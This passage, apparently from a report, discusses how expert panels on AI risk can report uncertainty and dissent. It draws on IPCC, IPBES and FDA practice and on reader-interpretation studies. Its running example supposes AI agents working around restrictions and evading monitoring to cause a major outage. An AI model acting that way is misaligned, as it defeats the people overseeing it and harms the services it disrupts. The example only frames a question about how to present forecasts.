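The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 97% chance is "extremely likely", "very likely" and "likely". A writer using the IPCC's scale could correctly apply "unlikely" to both camps' median estimates in the eight-week project, 20% and 0.12%. On EFSA's scale, 20% would be "unlikely" and 0.12% "almost impossible". An AI panel should therefore use a scale without overlaps. It should also add steps below 1%, since a 0.9% chance of catastrophe and a 0.001% chance justify very different precautions.

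Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range such as 90–95% to a likelihood term when authors know enough to give one. They reserve likelihood terms for findings in which authors have high or very high confidence. But Teigen points out that IPCC reports repeatedly use "can" and "could", which have no defined meaning. A consensus report on AI could also fall back on such terms.

A likelihood term expresses a single range of probability, which is the main problem for a divided panel. Members who disagree have to merge their estimates before they can choose a term, so the term doesn't show their disagreement.

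### Confidence in the evidence

The IPCC has a second scale because a probability can be well or poorly supported. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, illustrate this with a coin. Someone who tosses a coin and covers it should give heads a 50% chance. But if the coin came from a trickster, it might have two heads, which casts doubt on the reasoning behind the 50%.

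IPCC authors express this second sort of doubt as very low, low, medium, high or very high confidence. To choose a level, they rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement as low, medium or high. The table shows what Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to report for each combination of evidence and agreement.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
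|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |
| Low agreement | The two ratings only | No specific rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |

Confidence should rise towards the top right, but the guidance doesn't tie any box to a particular level, which is a serious flaw. Suppose that only three small studies have tested whether AI agents can evade some kind of monitoring, and all three find that they can, while 50 good studies on another question are evenly split. The first finding belongs in the top left corner and the second in the bottom right, but authors could reasonably label both "medium confidence".

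An official needs to tell these cases apart. Paying for more studies makes sense in the first. In the second, another 50 studies might split the same way, and it would be better to find out why the results differ.

"Agreement" also has a limited meaning. In the IPCC's (2013) procedures for preparing reports, it refers to agreement in the scientific literature, not among panel members. Panel members can be deeply divided even when most studies agree, for instance if some members suspect that every study has the same weakness.

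Authors can avoid the flaw by printing both ratings, such as "robust evidence, low agreement", instead of the single confidence level. In practice, they tend to do this only in the parts of a report that few people read. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) counted the uncertainty terms in three IPCC special reports published in 2018 and 2019. The chapters often rated evidence and agreement, but one of the three summaries for policymakers had no such ratings, and in the other two they made up 1.5% and 0.5% of the uncertainty terms. Confidence levels made up between 79% and 98.5%.

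Terms for low certainty also nearly disappeared between the chapters and the summaries. Janzwood interviewed 14 people who had worked on two of the reports, and all of them thought summaries should mostly present the firmest findings. One author expected governments to respond to a low-confidence statement by asking "why are you telling us about it?" Leaving out low-confidence findings is understandable when space is short, but an AI panel that did the same could omit loss of control from its summary because experts disagree about it. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow for such cases by reserving low-confidence findings for areas of major concern and encouraging authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe effects.

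Even a well-chosen label can be hard to interpret. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) quotes an IPCC sentence that makes two claims: that nobody knows exactly how much warming would trigger a tipping point, and that the risk of crossing several tipping points increases as temperatures rise. The sentence ends with "(medium confidence)", but readers can't tell whether this applies to one claim or both. Writers can prevent this by giving each claim its own sentence.

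People also disagree about how the likelihood and confidence scales fit together. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence is not a probability, yet *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* treats "medium confidence" as roughly "more likely than not", a standard that courts use. Most of the authors Janzwood interviewed thought a likelihood term described the output of a study or model, and confidence described how much to trust that output. One thought "very likely" and "very confident" meant much the same thing.

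Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed a repair in *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (2018). Report authors would first rank the available probability estimates by plausibility. If the most plausible estimates put the chance of an outcome between 0 and 10%, the authors might report that range with medium confidence. To claim high confidence, they would have to include less plausible estimates, which would usually widen the range. This would suit a split panel, which could print a narrow range and a wide one side by side.

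But *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical reply, argues that climate scientists rarely have a full set of estimates to rank and have no principled way to rank them. AI panels would have even more trouble, because their members often disagree about which estimates are plausible.

### A category for unresolved questions

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), roughly the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, also rates evidence and agreement, but it gives each combination its own name.

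| | Less evidence, or weaker | More evidence, and better |
|---|---|---|
| Higher agreement | Established but incomplete | Well established |
| Lower agreement | Inconclusive | Unresolved |

In this scheme, the three small studies that all agree would be "established but incomplete", and the 50 studies that split would be "unresolved". "Established" is a strong word for three small studies, and some readers will think "unresolved" and "inconclusive" mean the same thing. But the scheme separates two cases that "medium confidence" combines, and it lets writers include a dispute in a summary without implying that the evidence is weak.

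EFSA's guidance is more detailed, but less helpful for this purpose. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) lists eight ways an EFSA assessment may express uncertainty, ranging from a plain conclusion, through a description in words and an "inconclusive assessment", to exact probabilities and full distributions. None is specifically for experts who have reached different conclusions, so EFSA staff could follow the list and describe precisely how uncertain a panel was without mentioning that it was divided.

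An AI panel could mark a question "unresolved" in its summary. Readers would then know that experts disagree, but not how many hold each view or why.

### Formal rules for dissent

Bommasani's proposal for consensus at NeurIPS uses the IPCC as a model. Bommasani writes that when IPCC authors can't agree, their reports record the dissent of any author or reviewer in attached comments. The IPCC's own rules support a weaker version of this claim.

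Under the IPCC procedures, lead authors must record views that are scientifically or technically valid but that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. They should identify differing views that have significant support and give the arguments for them. Review editors, who check how authors deal with comments, must make sure that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain. After accepting a report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies on its website.

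These rules provide for dissent, but they don't give individual authors or reviewers a right to attach a signed comment to the report. Reviewers' comments are published separately, so an official who read only the summary would see none of them. The rules also don't require authors to state how many experts hold each view.

Government representatives approve each IPCC summary line by line, so a separate rule covers their disagreements. The IPCC's governing principles (IPCC 2013) require it to do its best to reach consensus on a report. If it fails, it must explain the differing views and, on request, record them. Scientific differences go in the scientific document, and differences over policy or procedure go in the record of the meeting. Because a government's objection to a finding is not evidence against it, AI panels could usefully copy this separation.

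The IPCC also has a written form for disputes that arise after publication. If outside experts have reviewed an alleged factual error and the people responsible still cannot agree on how to correct it, the IPCC's chair can sign a "Contested Erratum", which describes the claimed error and explains that nobody can settle it before the next assessment. The procedure does not cover differences of opinion.

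Other bodies go further in showing who disagrees, or how many. The US National Academies, which advise the federal government, aim for consensus, but a committee member who cannot accept a conclusion may publish a minority statement in the report. This is a signed or attributed text explaining where and why some members dissent. In a 2002 Academies report on fuel economy standards, most committee members concluded that making cars lighter and smaller in the 1970s and early 1980s had probably led to between 1,300 and 2,600 extra traffic deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, dissented in an appendix, arguing that the link between weight and safety was too complex to support such an estimate.

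The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes working groups to judge whether things such as chemicals and foods can cause cancer. Under its preamble, which sets out their methods, a group whose members interpret the science in significantly different ways should summarise the alternative interpretations, give the scientific reasoning for each, and indicate how much support each has. This rule puts two of the four facts an official needs, the reasons and the numbers, next to the finding.

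Advisory committees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often vote. Members vote simultaneously to avoid influencing one another, then state their votes and reasons for the record. In November 2020, the FDA asked a committee whether it was reasonable to treat one trial as the primary evidence that aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was effective. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June because it reduced a protein in the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. The vote did not bind the agency, but it let the public see that the agency had disagreed with its advisers. The case also shows that the choice of question matters, because the committee had not voted on the argument that the FDA eventually used.

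### A panel splits 12 to 8

To compare these forms, we can imagine a panel of 20 that has to judge whether, by 2030, an AI agent will work around a restriction and thereby cause a major outage at a bank, hospital or power company. Twelve members put the chance at 80%, and eight put it at 5%.

All 20 have read the same evidence. The twelve give most weight to laboratory tests, in which agents with a difficult task often get round restrictions. The eight object that researchers design these tests to provoke bad behaviour. They give most weight to the records of companies that already use agents, where such behaviour is rare and staff usually catch it. The twelve object that these records mostly cover easy tasks and older agents.

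If the panel uses a likelihood term, it has to combine the estimates. The average is (12 × 80 + 8 × 5) / 20 = 50%, so the finding would be:

> It is about as likely as not that an AI agent will cause a major outage by 2030.

No member of the panel believes this. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, which is how many readers would take it. The median is 80%, so a panel that used it would write "likely" and not represent the eight at all.

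A confidence level does no better:

> An AI agent will cause a major outage by 2030 (medium confidence).

Readers now see a slightly weakened version of the majority's view. They can't tell whether all 20 members were moderately confident or the panel was divided, and some will take "medium" to mean about 50%.

With the IPBES term, the panel could write:

> Whether an AI agent will cause a major outage by 2030 is unresolved.

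This is the shortest accurate version, but it would be just as accurate if the panel had split 10 to 10, or if its members disagreed about how banks protect their systems rather than about which evidence to trust.

A vote supplies the numbers:

> Will an AI agent cause a major outage by 2030? Yes: 12. No: 8.

A vote leaves out the members' reasons, unless the panel publishes them too. It also leaves out how sure the members are. The vote would have been the same if the twelve had put the chance at 51% and the eight at 49%, even though they would hardly have disagreed.

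If the panel adopts the majority's view as its finding, the eight could add a minority statement:

> We do not accept this finding. Companies' records show that agents rarely work around restrictions and that staff usually catch them when they do. The laboratory tests exaggerate the danger because researchers design them to provoke this behaviour. We put the chance of a major outage at about 5%. [Eight signatures]

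A reader learns who the eight are and gets their argument in their own words. But the main text presents the view of 60% of the panel as the whole panel's view. Anyone who reads only the finding may never learn about the other 40%, and readers who do find the statement may assume its signatories are a fringe.

Finally, the panel could follow IARC's approach:

> The panel disagrees about whether an AI agent will cause a major outage by 2030. Twelve of its 20 members put the chance at about 80%, because agents often work around restrictions in laboratory tests. Eight put it at about 5%, because companies' records show that agents rarely do this and that staff usually catch it when they do. The two groups disagree mainly about which evidence better predicts how future agents will behave.

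This is the longest version for the main text, but it leaves out the least information. The panel could supply one of the missing facts by adding a sentence about the crux: "Both groups would reconsider if researchers tested the newest agents for a year on copies of real companies' systems." It should add this sentence only if it has asked the members and agreed on what would count as a clear result.

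The table compares what readers learn from each form.

| Form | How many dissent | Who | Why | What would change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term | No | No | No | No |
| Confidence level | No | No | No | No |
| "Unresolved" | No, only that experts differ | No | No | No |
| Vote | Yes | If the panel publishes names | If members explain their votes | No |
| Minority statement | Yes, if all dissenters sign | Yes | Yes, for the minority | If the minority adds it |
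| Alternative interpretations | Yes | If the panel adds it | Yes, for all sides | If the panel adds it |

A report usually needs to say something about who is on each side, though it doesn't always need to name them. Suppose that the twelve all work in university laboratories and that six of the eight work for companies selling AI agents. Those six know the operating records best, but they also have a financial interest in the answer. An official should know both facts. The panel can state them without naming anyone, which may suit members who would otherwise be afraid to dissent.

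### How writers misuse these forms

The phrase "some experts disagree" omits what share of experts disagree and why. If a sentence like this would be just as true of a different finding, it is boilerplate, and the writer should replace it with a number and a reason.

Annexes have room for a proper argument, but officials short of time may never open them, and a dissent there can go as unnoticed as the caveats about Iraq's weapons did. The panel can put the count and the main reason in the summary and leave the full argument for the annex.

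When only one expert dissents, the writer has to avoid false balance. The IPCC's test, that a view must be scientifically or technically valid, is a sensible place to start. A dissent that passes might get a clause in the main text ("one member disagrees, because...") and a short signed statement. It deserves more if the dissenter is the only specialist on the question, and the writer should mention that fact.

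Members may also dissent for strategic reasons. A member who works for an AI company might threaten a public dissent unless the others soften a sentence, and a member running a campaign might want to dissent for the publicity. A panel that badly wants unanimity is easy to pressure with such a threat. If it has decided from the start to publish dissents, it can respond by inviting the member to write one.

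That freedom could also tempt the majority to write a stronger finding than the evidence supports, because its members may stop listening to the minority once the minority has its own statement. So the panel should collect dissents while there is still time to revise the main text.

A few rules would discourage careless or tactical dissents. Dissenters should identify the sentence they reject, cite evidence, explain what would change their minds, and disclose their employers and funding. Each dissenting statement should have a fixed length and go through the same outside review as the rest of the report. The majority should meet the same standards when it replies.

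### Matching the form to the disagreement

Mastrandrea and colleagues advise author teams to decide early which findings need a collective view and which need a range of views, and to agree on a fair process before a dispute arises. An AI panel could do this with a short list of rules.

If the evidence for a finding is overwhelming and nobody seriously disputes the finding, the panel can state it as fact, without a qualifying term. If the members agree but have little evidence, they should give a confidence level and print the evidence rating beside it, so that readers don't mistake a lack of evidence for disagreement.

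For forecasts, a likelihood term works well if nearly all the members' estimates fall within its range. If ten members say 70% and ten say 85%, "likely" on EFSA's scale is a fair summary, although the panel should still print the numbers. A single term can't adequately summarize estimates that fall into separate clusters, as in the 12-to-8 example.

Disputes about which evidence to trust, and most of the large disputes about AI risk, call for alternative interpretations in the main text, with the number of members who support each. A minority statement is better when a few members reject a finding that nearly everyone else accepts, particularly if their argument is too technical to explain in a sentence.

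A vote makes sense when a government has asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular model has passed its safety tests, and needs an answer by a certain date. The panel should publish the exact question and each member's reasons. It should not vote on broad questions like "Is AI dangerous?", since members would vote the same way for incompatible reasons.

A vote is also the wrong way to settle a dispute about definitions. If some members use "loss of control" to include an incident that people stopped and others don't, the panel should define both senses and give an answer for each. When members agree on the facts but disagree about values, no calibrated term applies. The panel can set out the options, what each would cost and who would bear the risk, and state that choosing between them is the government's job.

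## How readers interpret hedged consensus and stated disagreement

Readers can misunderstand a panel's words even when the panel chooses them carefully. An official may read "very unlikely" as a one in three chance, or take an honest account of a dispute as a sign that the experts are incompetent. Psychologists have tested how people interpret both hedged wording and open disagreement, usually with members of the public and often using statements about climate change. They have tested far fewer officials, who may react differently.

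### How likely is "very unlikely"?

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report to 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability the authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant.

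The researchers split the participants into four groups. One saw only the sentences. Another also saw the IPCC's definitions of the likelihood terms and could reopen them with a button. The other two saw a numerical range beside each term, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one. The table compares the first two groups with the last two.

| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
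|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers' interpretations drifted towards 50%, especially for terms describing low probabilities. When the sentence gave no numbers, the median reader thought "very unlikely" meant 33%, the same as "unlikely". A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

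Some of the sentences with low-probability terms were hard to follow because the researchers had made them by rewording IPCC sentences in the negative. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would not continue to become more frequent. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives probably don't explain the whole effect.

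The table of definitions helped only slightly. For the four terms above, 6% of readers' ranges fell entirely within the IPCC's definition without the table, and 14% did with it. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the definition from 53% to 41%. That is still a high rate of error, given that the sentence itself contained the correct numbers.

A later study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples of the public, covering 17 languages. People in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than intended. Including numbers in the sentence again brought interpretations closer to the definitions. It also made interpretations more consistent across languages, which matters for a report that officials in dozens of countries will read in translation.

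Budescu also wants the IPCC to change its definitions to match how people use the words. When he and his colleagues based new cut-offs on Americans' everyday usage, about 40% of Australian and British readings fitted them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. This change would be an improvement for most findings, but it would cause a problem for AI risk. The public uses "very unlikely" for a wide range of probabilities, so a definition based on public usage would put a 1% chance of catastrophe and a much higher chance under the same label.

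### Putting the number where people will see it

In a second set of experiments, reported in *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed eight statements from American intelligence reports to 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. They compared four ways of presenting the US intelligence agencies' own scale of probability terms, whose ranges don't overlap.

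Each reader's score measured how far the reader's range overlapped with the official one. If the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20% and a reader thinks the term means 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points (5 to 15) and together cover 19 (1 to 20). The overlap is therefore 10/19, or about 53%.

| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
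|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By clicking a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| By moving the cursor over the term | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the term | 66% | 82% |

The link to the table had little effect, partly because most people didn't use it. Only 47% of those who had the link clicked it at all, and they did so for an average of two of the eight statements. Even among people who opened the table, the average overlap was only 44%. A panel that defines its terms far from where it uses them should expect most readers to guess what they mean.

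Readers' interpretations of "unlikely" and "very unlikely" also varied more than their interpretations of "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues mention an experiment by other researchers in which people's readings were closer to the intended meaning when they saw both ends of a range, such as "66–100%", than when they saw only "> 66%". Many of the probabilities in a report on severe risks are low, so the writer can apply both findings by printing "1–5%" in full instead of relying on "very unlikely" or "under 5%".

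In the climate studies, people's interpretations varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and her co-authors, however, found no link between political orientation and people's best estimates for the intelligence statements. If AI becomes a more partisan subject, interpretations of a report on it may therefore become more partisan too.

Writers often resist numbers more than readers do. Teigen describes a paradox in which speakers prefer to use words but listeners prefer numbers. Some writers fear that a number will look calculated when it is only a judgement. Analysts in one Canadian intelligence unit had this worry when their director asked them to add figures to their terms, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". He ran the trial from 2004 to 2011 and reported that the analysts got used to the practice and that the numbers drew more attention to their judgements.

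### The writers may not agree on the words either

All these experiments compare readers' interpretations with an official definition, which assumes that the experts who write the reports share that definition. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (Ebert, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by asking 19 of Scotland's 24 professional avalanche forecasters how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if a forecast said that triggering an avalanche was "likely".

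Ten of the 19 forecasters gave "likely" a value of 50 or less. Their answers ranged from 8 to 64 for "likely" and from 28 to 90 for "very likely". On average, the forecasters gave similar figures to the skiers and climbers who use the forecasts (48 and 50 for "likely"), but that doesn't help much when a skier is reading one person's forecast.

Ebert and colleagues offer several explanations. A forecaster may consider even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche alarmingly high, so calling it "unlikely" would seem irresponsible. The forecasters also know that the official description of a "high" danger level uses the word "likely", although the real chance on a given slope at that level may be at most 10%. The question format may also have lowered the answers, since members of the public gave lower figures when asked for a number of slopes out of 100 than when asked for a percentage.

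The first explanation is a concern for anyone drafting a report on AI, because experts could all sign the same sentence without noticing that they disagree. Experts who think a 10% chance of losing control of AI systems is intolerable may feel that "likely" is the responsible word for it, while their colleagues reserve the word for a 70% chance.

Vaguer hedges can be read in even more ways. Teigen points out that people often weaken bad news out of politeness. A doctor may say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant while thinking it probably is. Patients often recognise such understatements, but those who take them literally are misled. An official who reads that monitoring methods "may" fail can't tell whether the experts are also being tactful.

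Budescu and colleagues accept that vague terms help authors bridge their disagreements, but suspect that readers' interpretations often vary more than the authors' opinions do. If so, a panel that uses a vague word to cover a small disagreement will often leave its readers with a wider range of views than its members held.

### Vague experts and conflicting experts

Putting numbers in the text helps readers understand what a term means, but it doesn't settle how to present a split among experts. Two experts estimating the chance of a flood might both say it is between 0.5% and 2%, or one might say 0.5% and the other 2%. The range is the same, but in the first case the experts agree on an imprecise answer, while in the second they give precise answers that conflict. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, calls this imprecision ambiguity and explains that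 it can come from a single message, whereas conflict needs at least two.

A panel faces much the same choice. Readers see imprecision if it merges its members' estimates into one range that everyone signs, and conflict if it reports the members' differing estimates separately.

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reported three studies in which people compared two equally believable sources that agreed on a vague message with two that contradicted each other. People generally preferred the vague sources and thought the conflicting ones less credible.

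The preference was clear only when the outcome was good. When the outcome was bad, people were almost evenly split, and when a bad outcome was very probable, they even preferred the conflicting sources, perhaps because one of them offered some hope. But the conflicting sources seemed less credible whether the outcome was good or bad. Since AI risk reports are mostly about bad outcomes, their readers may not mind seeing a disagreement as much as panels fear, though they may still think less of the experts.

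### What insurers charged

Few of the people in such experiments make decisions about risk for a living. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) tested 80 people from American insurance companies, nearly two-thirds of them actuaries. The insurers imagined covering 1,000 homes against a flood, a hurricane or a house fire that would cost $100,000 for each damaged home. Two modelling firms estimated the annual risk for them. Depending on the scenario, both firms estimated 1%, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or one estimated 0.5% and the other 2%.

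For one-year contracts, the insurers charged 25% more on average when the firms gave a shared range than when both said 1%, and 30% more when the firms conflicted. Averaging may explain part of this increase, because the average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who just averaged the figures would also charge 25% more. The researchers tried to allow for this, but their accepted manuscript gives the expected loss as $1,125 instead of $1,250 (1.25% of $100,000). Averaging can't explain the whole increase, because median prices rose by at least 50%.

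This problem affects both uncertain cases equally, so they can still be compared. The next table shows how much more the insurers charged when experts disagreed than when they gave a shared range.

| Hazard | One-year contract | 20-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | 8.5% more | 30.4% more |
| Hurricane | 13.9% more | 16.3% more |
| House fire | 8.3% less | 29.4% less |
| All three | 4.5% more | 2.7% more |

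Only the differences for fire were statistically significant, and they were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Across all three hazards, a difference as large as 4.5% would often occur by chance (p = 0.45). The experiment is therefore good evidence that these professionals charged more for uncertainty, but not that they charged more for conflict than for imprecision.

Conflict between the firms lowered the insurers' opinion of them, at least for fire. When the firms agreed on 1%, 58% of the insurers thought that both had done their work very well, and 15% thought that at least one had not done its work well. When the firms conflicted, those shares were 20% and 44%. Yet fire was also the hazard for which the insurers charged less under conflict, so readers can lose respect for experts without becoming more cautious.

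Fire was different because insurers have plenty of data on house fires and expect competent firms to agree about them. For fire, 70% of the insurers saw nothing unusual in the estimates when both firms said 1%, but only 20% did when the firms disagreed. For floods and hurricanes, their answers did not differ significantly between the two cases. An official who knows that nobody can yet forecast AI well might react to expert disagreement as the insurers did for hurricanes, while one who expects experts to have a settled answer might react as they did for fire. No one has tested this, but the possibility is a good reason for a report to explain early why a question is hard.

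### Why the same spread looks different

When experts conflict, readers can doubt both the facts and the people reporting them. *Conflictive Uncertainty: A Framework for Understanding the Aversion to Conflicting Information in Social Contexts*, a recent attempt to organise the research, separates these two kinds of doubt. A vague answer that experts share mainly raises doubt about the facts. When experts contradict each other, readers also have to ask which of them to believe.

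The insurers were more likely to think the task was very difficult when both firms gave the same wide range than when both gave the same precise figure. When the firms contradicted each other, the insurers were more inclined to blame the firms. Smithson adds a social reason, which is that many people are uncomfortable disagreeing with an expert. They can agree with two vague experts and share their uncertainty, but they must disagree with at least one of two experts who conflict.

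These reactions are partly reasonable. If one expert is sure of 0.5% and another is sure of 2%, at least one is wrong, whereas two experts who both say "0.5% to 2%" may both be right. But disagreement is also evidence that the experts have judged for themselves, as Dellsén argued in discussing unanimity, and a reader who learns only that two experts conflict may miss this.

People also seem to combine the numbers differently. According to *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, they tend to make more pessimistic estimates when sources conflict than when sources are vague. They may feel that they have to choose one source and that the gloomier one is more prudent. When given a range, they mostly choose a figure near the middle. Smithson reanalysed the multi-country data on IPCC terms and found that 75% of people's best estimates were within five percentage points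 of the midpoint between their own lowest and highest figures.

On a hypothetical panel, twelve members put the chance of a major AI-caused outage at 80% and eight put it at 5%. If the panel printed "5–80%", many readers would probably assume a figure near 42%, which no member believes. If it printed both positions, some readers might take 80% as the panel's answer. That would also be a distortion, but most members do hold that view, and readers could see that others disagree.

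In the experiments on conflict, participants usually saw two bare messages, with nothing about why the sources differed or how many other experts took each side. This limitation makes the results less discouraging for panels, because a report that documents disagreement gives readers both kinds of information. That information might reassure readers that each side has a case, or it might make the conflict more vivid, and these experiments can't show which.

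### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

van der Bles and colleagues noted in their 2019 review that many scientists and policymakers assume that it does. They found little research on the question, and what there was did not show that admitting uncertainty necessarily puts people off.

Members of the same team then ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, and published them in 2020 as *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Participants read a figure on a topic such as immigration or global warming, presented alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was verbal. A public body can therefore print a range beside its estimate with little risk to the average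 reader's trust. The risk is somewhat greater with a vague verbal warning, which writers tend to use when they want to be careful.

However, these were figures from a single source. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice separated several kinds of uncertainty in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), which covers experiments by many researchers. Error ranges and probabilities usually had neutral or positive effects on readers, while disagreement among scientists more often had negative effects. This fits the studies of imprecision and conflict, and it means a panel can't cite the research on ranges as proof that readers will accept open dissent equally well.

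Readers can also be right to lose trust. If the experts really are divided, readers should rely on any one of them less than they would if the field agreed. Reporting the division would do harm only if readers came to distrust findings that nobody disputes, or thought the division was wider than it is.

### Does dissent weaken support for action?

In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen report a survey experiment on Americans. They varied how much scientists were said to agree about an environmental problem, and found that even modest dissent reduced support for a policy to deal with it. Panel chairs who worry about this effect may prefer to keep a dispute out of the summary.

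Telling people about a consensus may not raise their support for action, even if dissent lowers it. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues tested a consensus message on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change made their estimates of the consensus more accurate, by 0.47 standard deviations. It strengthened their own beliefs by only about 0.1 standard deviations or less, and did not directly increase their support for public action.

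If we compared a random person who has read the message with a random person who hasn't, the one who has read it would score higher about 63% of the time, given an effect of 0.47 and normally distributed answers. With an effect of 0.1, the figure would be about 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The two studies differ in too many ways to compare neatly. Many participants in the second had heard about climate change for decades, so one more message was unlikely to change their politics. A report of dissent may influence people more when the problem is less familiar, because they have less other information to rely on. AI in 2026 is between a familiar problem and an unfamiliar one, since the public has heard a great deal about its dangers but most people have not had decades to form an opinion.

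Even if dissent reduces support, that doesn't justify hiding it. Support that depends on readers not knowing about a dispute won't last long after a journalist finds a dissenter. The finding is better taken as another reason to state what share of experts holds each view, so that readers don't overestimate the size of the minority.

### What happens when the readers are officials

Climate negotiators are much closer to the intended readers of an AI safety report than students are. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, Valentina Bosetti and her colleagues asked negotiators and other policymakers how much warming they expected by 2100, then showed them climate model forecasts and asked again. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017) reports that the policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs.

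Policymakers who saw the individual models' results as well as the statistical range revised their estimates further towards the forecasts than those who saw only the range. When the researchers repeated the experiment with European MBA students, the students revised their estimates further than the policymakers had, but the format had no effect on them. If the researchers had tested only students, they would have concluded that the extra detail made no difference.

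A panel could take this as support for plotting each member's estimate in the part of a report that officials read. But policymakers might have reacted differently to estimates from 20 named scientists, who may argue with one another or work for companies with a stake in the answer. Climate model estimates also tend to cluster around a middle value more than estimates from the two camps on AI risk do.

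Hart and colleagues ask researchers to include decision-makers in future tests, because these readers may reach different conclusions depending on how a report presents uncertainty. Few studies have done so, apart from those of the insurers and the negotiators. The insurers were not accountable to the public, and the negotiators gave estimates without having to make a decision. Neither study shows how a minister uses a report that describes divided expert opinion when a vote is due the next week.

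### How far do the results carry over to AI?

No published experiment seems to have tested how readers respond to disagreement among AI experts. A few recent studies come close, and they are mostly about the public.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments on messages about agreement among scientists. The messages raised support for AI research indirectly, by making people think that scientists agreed, which gave them more favourable beliefs and more hope. So perceptions of consensus can matter for AI as they do for climate. But the study was about the benefits of AI, and it did not test how people respond to news that scientists disagree.

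Other studies tested arguments or themes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended an event at Harvard. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates of the risk and nobody lowered them, while the few self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them. People also became more confident on average, including those whose estimates stayed the same. The audience had chosen to attend and was already worried, so the size of the shift is weak evidence of how officials would respond, but the results suggest that newcomers and specialists can draw opposite conclusions from the same material.

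*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, behind risks to jobs and children. Readers who are indifferent to a paragraph on loss of control may therefore be reacting more to its subject than to how the panel reports its disagreement. Counterarguments may also influence readers strongly. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll on arguments for AI risk, and one reader commented that adding counterarguments had "dramatically" reversed the effect. If so, the order and length of the two sides' arguments in a report could matter a great deal.

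The public may also have less goodwill toward AI experts than toward other scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center compared American adults' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that people viewed AI scientists with the most suspicion, mainly because they worried that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. Open conflict among AI scientists might damage their credibility further, or it might help if the public suspects them of hiding their disagreements and sees that they don't.

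The results on probability words should apply best to reports on AI risk. People's interpretations drifted towards the middle or varied widely whether the subject was heat waves, Afghanistan or avalanches, and it would be surprising if they read "unlikely" more precisely in a report on AI. The preference for vague agreement over conflict probably applies too, but more weakly, because it shrank when outcomes were bad and did not clearly appear in the insurers' prices.

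The climate results on policy support are the least reliable guide for reports on AI risk. In climate science, a small minority disputes a finding that nearly everyone accepts, and the experiments mostly test how readers respond to hearing about one group or the other. Experts have no such consensus on loss of control. Those who disagree about the danger may also support the same precautions, so their disagreement need not be a reason against acting. For example, the two camps in the joint *AI 2027* article both supported audits and whistleblower protection.

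### Writing and testing the summary page

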